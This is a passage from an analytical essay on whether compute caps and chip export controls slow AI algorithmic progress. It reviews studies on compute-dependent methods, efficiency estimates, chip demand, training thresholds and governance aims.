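| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
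| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

The Transformer, the most important method on the list, was among those that required the least compute. Google's researchers ran their Transformer experiments on one machine with eight chips, which together were about a twelfth as fast as a single H100. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all of those experiments in a little over a day.

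Nine of the 36 methods took negligible compute to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics faster, so nobody has to train a model to check the answer. They can still require many chips at once, as ZeRO did.

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under a cap on compute. About half would have fitted under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett also doubts that US export controls slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware.

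Losing half of the methods is a substantial loss, and a count gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer. The catalogue also includes only published experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments took the other 90%. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. If a group tries ten ideas for each one that works, and each idea takes a similar amount of compute, a discovery takes ten times the compute that the catalogue shows.

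Barnett's figures also leave out later tests at larger scale, the earlier work that each method built on, and all unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner, which the figures don't reflect either. Barnett expects they would also have turned to methods that take little compute to develop and are useful in small systems, as the theory of induced innovation predicts. These omissions bias the figures in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

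Leaving out the negligible cases, the compute behind each new method also grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. The compute chips provide per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Some of the growth in compute may reflect convenience rather than need, because people with more chips tend to run larger experiments. If the growth continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies could afford that many, which is about half the number of chips in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, but most universities could not.

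### More researchers instead of more chips

A laboratory with few chips might compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly firms shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back.

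Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute very good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run, rather than by FLOP, because research on large models may require experiments on nearly the same scale. They then estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

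The same history can suggest that compute and labor are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while frontier models grow a hundredfold, so a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Wages double, and firms spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, firms are spending a larger share on an input that has become cheaper relative to wages, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. If it is measured in experiments, the input has become more expensive relative to wages, and the growing share is what we would expect from complements.

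The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The first version would still hold if one third were the wrong ratio, but not if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive.

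### Methods that work in small models

Even if researchers under a compute cap had found every idea, the ideas might have helped them less. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only in large models. They tested five methods on small copies of GPT-2, training each version for 50,000 steps. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needed.

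| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware could not stop all progress. They class layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. Layer normalisation is an older technique related to RMSNorm, rotary embeddings encode how far apart two tokens are, and FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of FLOP.

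The often-quoted gain of 3.5 comes only from the smaller model. It fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, which casts doubt on whether these methods are independent of scale. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also shorter than a full training run, which would have taken about 600,000 steps, so the results may mostly reflect how quickly a model learns at the start.

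Multi-query attention, which shares keys and values between heads, and sparse attention both made the smaller model worse. A researcher who could train nothing larger might have dropped them, although DeepSeek's models now use later versions of both. The figures for the larger model are less reliable, because with either change it ended with a lower loss than the plain model, which by the definition above should give a gain of more than 1.

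Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results for the largest improvements. They put the gain at 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for a mixture of experts, and classed both as dependent on compute. The figure of 11 is the ratio of GPU hours between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so it is not independent evidence.

### A lead that grows with compute

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms had made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for individual changes that could together explain this gain. They trained small Transformers, each with one modern component removed, and compared them with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time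 and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once.

Most of the components gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at about 10^15 FLOP. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other work for three things they had not tested: a factor of 2 for a mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

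Their explanation is that the Transformer's advantage depends on how much compute people use. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A/C^α

where L is the loss, C is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), and the Transformer's gain grows as

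C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

On a chart with logarithmic axes, both designs follow straight downward lines, but the Transformer's line is steeper. The horizontal distance between the lines shows the compute-equivalent gain, which grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute used by the Transformer | Times more compute the LSTM needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 | Small experiments |
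| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 29 | Small experiments |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 | 77 | Extrapolated |
| Typical of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | about 1,300 | Extrapolated |

The last row combines two changes. A 2017-style Transformer, trained with the balance of model size and text that OpenAI recommended in 2020, gains a factor of 352 over the LSTM. Correcting that balance, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla in 2022, multiplies the gain by 3.7.

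The gain from that correction also depends on compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it was almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and a factor of about 7 at 10^23. Someone limited to small training runs would have gained little from the correction and had little chance of noticing the mistake. The calculation assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's advice, which is uncertain for many models.

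The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the corrected balance for 16%, so two of the decade's changes make up 88%. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data may fill part of the gap.

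The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curve to about 65,000 times more compute. Narrowing or widening the gap between the two exponents by a quarter changes the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, a range that includes the older estimate. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers but hardly any time tuning large LSTMs. The growth of the Transformer's lead with compute is therefore much more certain than the size of that lead. The two changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain throughout the tested range, and earlier experiments on speech also found that Transformers improve faster with scale.

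*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the paper understates its own case. Gundlach and colleagues assigned the mixture of experts a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP from one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP from another. The gain rises with compute in both studies, though they disagree about its size. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's saving came from its mixture of experts, so the best-known example of efficiency under chip controls probably relied on a method that helps most those with many chips.

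### How fast algorithms improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that if everyone had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then built larger models without inventing anything new, the usual method would still record algorithmic progress every year, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

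So a yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison and on how much compute people use. The published rates also differ widely. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same performance falls each year.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | Pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6 | 2–50 | Mostly pre-training |
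| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 | 2–50 | All training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | – | Pre-training with growing compute, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Pre-training with at most 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 |

The first three rows come from observing models that companies released for other reasons. One approach compares the compute used by pairs of models with similar scores. *Rosetta Stone* found yearly factors from 2 to 400 this way, with a median of about 10, and calls the method unreliable. If GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later on a fifth of the compute, the method would give an implausible yearly factor of 244 million.

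A different weakness of the statistical approach is that it usually assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's argument that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, and that allowing for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's figure of 10 is explicitly a guess and includes gains from post-training. The *Rosetta Stone* figure includes only some of those gains, and the 2024 estimate includes none. Many recent gains have come from post-training, so a rate above 3 for the past two years is quite plausible.

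Estimates of this rate in work for policymakers are uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, and finds that this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer.

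Patel and Han ran a controlled experiment, training models on combinations of one openly published training recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text alone gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes alone a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain (1.57-fold a year, compounded over six years), rather than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied, so these gains overlap too. The models were tested on ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Careful filtering may also matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

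*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own advantage. Between the first and last parts of the period, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.4 per year. But at the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Among the major developers' smaller models, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50.

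Their result for the frontier is probably too strong. They compare Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two, but Llama 2 was not at the frontier in 2023. By the 6ND rule, it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, many times less than the estimates for GPT-4, which was already on sale. Their estimates of each developer's own advantage also need care. They find Microsoft's models 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. But Microsoft trained its phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models, and the estimates leave out the compute used for OpenAI's models.

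The estimate of Chinese laboratories' extra efficiency depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. With the factor of 3, the expected lag was ten months and the observed lag about seven, which implied an extra efficiency of 1.9. With a factor of only 1.57, the expected lag is 14 months and the extra efficiency rises to 2.7. With Epoch AI's factor of 10, the expected lag is just under seven months, which leaves no extra efficiency for scarcity to explain.

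### Progress with compute held still

These studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. Three of them used small training runs to measure how much changes to the model and its training improve efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 to 3.5 times from their combination of methods, Gundlach and colleagues found 2.6 times from everything that does not depend on scale, and Patel and Han found 3.7 times from six years of recipes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a gain of less than 10 times from everything since 2018 apart from the Transformer, better data and longer texts. Barnett's catalogue lists many such methods, and many of them took little compute to find. But the combined gain from methods that take little compute to find and are useful at any scale is small.

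If a cap had held every training run at the 2017 level, about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers would still have gained about 77-fold from the Transformer. The corrected balance would have contributed nothing, and the other improvements at most 2.6-fold, for a total gain of at most about 200-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The Transformer was available from the first year of the cap, so almost all later progress would have come from the other improvements. Developers would also have lost the growth in compute, which was several thousandfold over the same six years.

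Better text is the main exception. Patel and Han's factor of 12 was available at small scale, and collecting and filtering text takes far less compute than training a large model. Their combined rate of 1.57 a year is the best experimental estimate of progress at a laboratory with fixed compute, although it covers only pre-training. At that rate, a laboratory with an eighth of the leader's compute would need 4.6 years to reach today's frontier, rather than the 1.9 years implied by a factor of 3 a year. Forethought used an earlier version of the Gundlach results to compare gains over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025. The gain was a factor of 21,400 with growing compute and 155 with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, and most of the 155 came from the Transformer.

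This matters much more for a freeze on compute than for a constant handicap. A Chinese laboratory that also trains Transformers but has an eighth of the leader's chips is behind by a factor of eight in compute, no matter how far ahead of LSTMs both are. It will still get the benefits of scale later, as long as its compute keeps growing.

Nobody has measured how much post-training depends on scale. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, probably the most important advance since 2024, requires a model that already solves some of the problems. Forethought expects the method's benefit to grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence that it does. Epoch AI suggests that training for reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. If so, researchers under Barnett's GPT-2 cap could have tried such training and reasonably given it up.

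Scale also helps researchers see which ideas are good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training for GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas look good only at large scale, where some become hard to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. If a compute cap delays an idea, that idea may therefore be easier to recognise, and more valuable when found, once larger training runs are possible again.

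## Slower progress or another route: the policy arguments

A government may restrict compute or data to delay the most capable models everywhere, hold back one rival, keep a dangerous capability from small actors, or limit the use of people's data. The same restriction can achieve one of these aims but not another. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to restrictions as training becomes more efficient, because better methods help developers with few chips as well as those with many.

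### Who gains from better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that a developer gets a better model for the same spending. Both effects come from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

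Suppose a large laboratory can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run, a small one can use 10^25, and a new method triples efficiency. The table shows how many FLOP the old method would need to match each run.

| Who uses the new method | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 |
| Both | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Only the small laboratory | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
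| Only the large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 30 |

If both laboratories use a threefold efficiency improvement, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25, which is still more than the small laboratory can run. The small laboratory needs a tenfold reduction, which takes slightly more than two such improvements (ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1), or about two years if efficiency triples every year. By then the large laboratory's 10^26 FLOP run achieves what would originally have taken 10^27 FLOP, so it has a new capability when the small laboratory reaches the old one.

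The third row matters for the argument that chip controls backfire by making a rival more efficient. A method developed because of scarcity narrows the gap only while the rival keeps it secret or others choose not to use it. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them too.

Pilz and colleagues assume that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. They acknowledge that large developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Releasing a model's weights narrows it, since anyone who can run the model gets its capabilities at once.

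### Whether the lead lasts

If one laboratory always has ten times the compute of another, its lead can shrink or grow as both become more efficient, depending on how the lead is measured. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the curve L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155 for the loss of a well-balanced model. On that curve, the laboratories' losses start 0.043 apart and are 0.036 apart after both triple their efficiency. Suppose instead that users care about how long a task a model can complete, and that a task fails if any one step goes wrong. If errors per step fall in proportion to the loss above 1.7, and the small laboratory's model could initially handle ten-hour tasks, the large one's could handle 14.3-hour tasks. After the improvement, the figures are 11.9 and 16.9 hours, so the gap has grown from 4.3 hours to 5.1.

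Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out which measures behave in which way. They let the large developer's effective compute grow by a factor of b each year and the small one's by a smaller factor a, and ask whether the difference in performance P disappears in the long run:

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0

The difference disappears for every measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. For measures without an upper limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

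Under export controls, a restricted country therefore eventually catches up on bounded measures, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially, but controls can sustain a lasting gap on unbounded ones. Fogelson and colleagues add that even a tiny lead may matter if whoever is ahead takes the whole reward. A cyberattack on a defended network may be such a case.

Developers with small budgets may catch up too late for it to matter. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss widens for about three years, then shrinks. With an older scaling law, it widens for about ten years. Their data on real models are mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, the best were catching up with the best overall, but a comparison by model size suggested a constant or widening gap. They also warn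 that training on a model's own attempts, instead of human text, may not follow the same curve.

### Efficiency and the demand for chips

Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, Epoch AI argued that more efficient training would increase spending on chips, while many commentators expected it to reduce spending. Epoch AI's main evidence was that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving about threefold a year.

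Epoch AI argues that a better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. It also argues that better algorithms make AI services cheaper, and that if these services can replace other things firms buy, especially human work, firms will spend more of their budgets on AI. Both arguments apply to methods that still help at the largest scale, and Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's latent attention and load balancing to do so. Distillation mostly helps other developers catch up.

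Greater efficiency would mainly reduce total compute use if AI had few new uses left. As computing got cheaper, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, but its share then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects that if AI stopped at roughly the level of chatbots, halving the compute per answer would mainly reduce the total compute used.

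The historical evidence shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. A more direct test is to measure how buyers respond to prices. If the elasticity of demand is e, cutting both the price and the compute per token to a third multiplies the number of tokens by 3^e and total compute by 3^(e−1). Total compute therefore rises by 12% if e is 1.1 and falls by 20% if e is 0.8.

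*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses daily price differences between companies selling access to the same model to estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one. Some of that response comes from customers switching sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use, likewise finds that overall demand responds little to price, though some very cheap models attracted much more use.

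In the longer run, buyers seem to spend the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of matching the best 2023 performance has fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token has hardly changed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also reports that coding agents' use grew from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Quality-adjusted prices fell over those months, but people also gave the agents harder work, so price was not the only cause.

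Spending on data centres has also kept rising. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. On balance, Epoch AI's prediction has held up so far. If it continues to hold, each chip a restriction withholds becomes more valuable over time, so the restriction hurts its target more and gives the target more reason to evade it.

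### Shortages at rich laboratories

American laboratories ran short of compute in 2026 even though no restriction applied to them. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that several feared they had bought too little, and argues that the shortage could lead to breakthroughs. Its example is that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, and used the compute elsewhere. This shows that OpenAI changed what it makes, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI learned to make anything with less compute.

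A later price cut is a little more suggestive. Tunguz (2026) notes in *There's not enough AI* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80% in July. The model may have become cheaper to run, but competition from Chinese models could also explain the cut. Meanwhile, the large companies responded mainly by ordering more chips and buildings, and Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast only because suppliers were late.

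A stronger test may come in a few years. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, and have increased their compute quickly by taking a larger share. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If scarcity drives research on efficiency, these laboratories should then put more of their effort into saving compute.

### Thresholds that have to fall

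A government can limit training by banning runs above a fixed number of FLOP. But as Peter Barnett explains in *The Closing Window*, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, so a model that once required a banned run can later be trained legally. To keep restricting the same models, the government has to lower the threshold as fast as the compute requirement falls.

The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column is the time until one H100, running for a year at 40% of its peak speed, could train an equivalent model.

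| Yearly fall in required compute | Equivalent run after five years | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 years |
| 60-fold | 10^17 FLOP | 2 years |

Sixty-fold progress a year, the top of Barnett's range, is hard to believe for five years in a row, because it would cut the run to about five minutes on one chip. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year may be closer to what would happen under a strict cap, because some of the largest gains depend on scale.

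Barnett would restrict some research as well as training. Under the proposal, countries would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets developers spread one training run over many small clusters. Governments could lower the size threshold for monitoring, but they would then have to find many more clusters. To enforce the research ban, they might track the fairly small number of people able to advance the state of the art and interview them regularly.

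The regime focuses on training because a dangerous model is much harder to contain once it exists. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model takes only a few. The model's weights fit on an ordinary disk, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted. For now, Barnett recommends only measures that would keep a later halt possible, such as chips that report their location, controls on chip-making equipment, more information from developers, and talks with China.

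Critics can accept most of this reasoning and draw the opposite conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on total compute may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading, in which case governments would need far more monitoring or would have to regulate data, algorithms and research. People who think a catastrophe unlikely can reasonably object to interviews with scientists and inspections of military sites, but those who think it likely will see falling compute requirements as a reason to act while training still needs large, visible clusters. They disagree mainly about how great the danger is and whether governments would use such powers well, and research on efficiency cannot settle either question.

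### What each aim requires

Delaying the global frontier requires a limit on the leaders, which export controls do not impose. Effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year, including a threefold gain from better algorithms. If a cap stopped the growth in compute but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year under the cap would bring as much progress as about five months without it (ln 3/ln 12 ≈ 0.44). If the cap also slowed algorithmic gains to 1.57-fold a year, it would bring about two months' worth. Developers would find other routes, but on these figures their progress would still be much slower. Political pressure to lift the cap would probably grow, since better algorithms would make a larger training run increasingly rewarding.

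Holding back a rival depends on the ratio between the two sides' effective compute. Improvements that both sides adopt leave this ratio unchanged, so advocates of export controls are right that a more efficient China is not evidence of failure. Critics are also right that the resulting delay is short, since Chinese models have been only about seven months behind. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to lengthen that delay. A few months could be valuable in a winner-take-all contest, or if the leader uses the time to prepare defences, but they matter little if the concern is a capability that is equally harmful whenever the rival gets it.

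The access effect is most damaging to the third aim, keeping a capability from small actors. A limit on compute can at best delay them, and it won't do even that if somebody releases the weights of a capable model. Some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They favour overseeing the largest clusters, because most new dangers should appear there first, and building defences before smaller actors catch up. These could include stronger models that detect attacks, and controls on other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. Defence may not always work, because even a very good protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

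Limiting the use of people's data is different because a developer who finds another route has complied. Apertus, which left out sites that refuse AI crawlers, is a success by this standard even though it was no slower to train. It is less clear whether better methods also reduce companies' demand for data. According to *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which first described the access and performance effects, that depends on how the method works. The next record is worth less if the method has the same effect as adding a fixed amount of data, but Tucker and colleagues expect it to be worth more if the method multiplies the value of all data by some factor.

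The scaling law from the first section leads to a different result in the second case. The data penalty becomes B/(aD)^β, so one more token reduces it by 1/a^β as much as before. If a is 8 and β is 1/3, the next token reduces the penalty half as much. But a small reduction in error can be worth a lot of money. Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks it completes before a failure from 99 to 999, so a company might still want every record it can get.

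Even if companies collect less data, better methods let them learn more from the records they already hold. Tucker and colleagues give the example of predicting from less data whether a customer is pregnant. Companies would also have more reason to resist deletion requests. Data efficiency is therefore a poor substitute for rules about consent, and those rules have to cover copies of the data, since other sites often republish what an owner withholds.
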